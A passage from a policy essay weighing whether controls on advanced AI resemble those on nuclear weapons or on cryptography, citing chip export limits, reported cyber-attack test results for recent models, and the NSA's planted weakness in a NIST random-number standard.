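The scores are judgements, and the total weights every feature equally. If scarce material and the number of capable states counted double, nuclear weapons would have the same total as cryptography. Those two features give governments something to control, and in AI the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. But AI is also privately owned and used commercially, so its owners and users will resist control, and easy copying limits how long control lasts once a model leaks.

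The nuclear features look less durable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 reached about the same hacking ability as Mythos Preview within weeks, and that the British institute thinks such ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A government cannot easily stop companies from developing an ability that comes with the improvements their customers want. If Chinese developers stay only months behind, restricting one American model will gain defenders some time, as the trusted-partner scheme intends, but will not create a lasting monopoly.

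Cryptography is a poor guide to what would happen if controls on AI failed. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and open study made it stronger because outsiders found the flaws. A freely available hacking model would help attackers as well as defenders. Cryptography's resemblance to AI is a reason to expect that secrecy about AI will be hard to maintain, but not that openness will work out as well as it did for encryption.

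The NSA kept some influence over cryptography. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method could hold a secret key for predicting its output. They could find this flaw because NIST had published the standard. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014.
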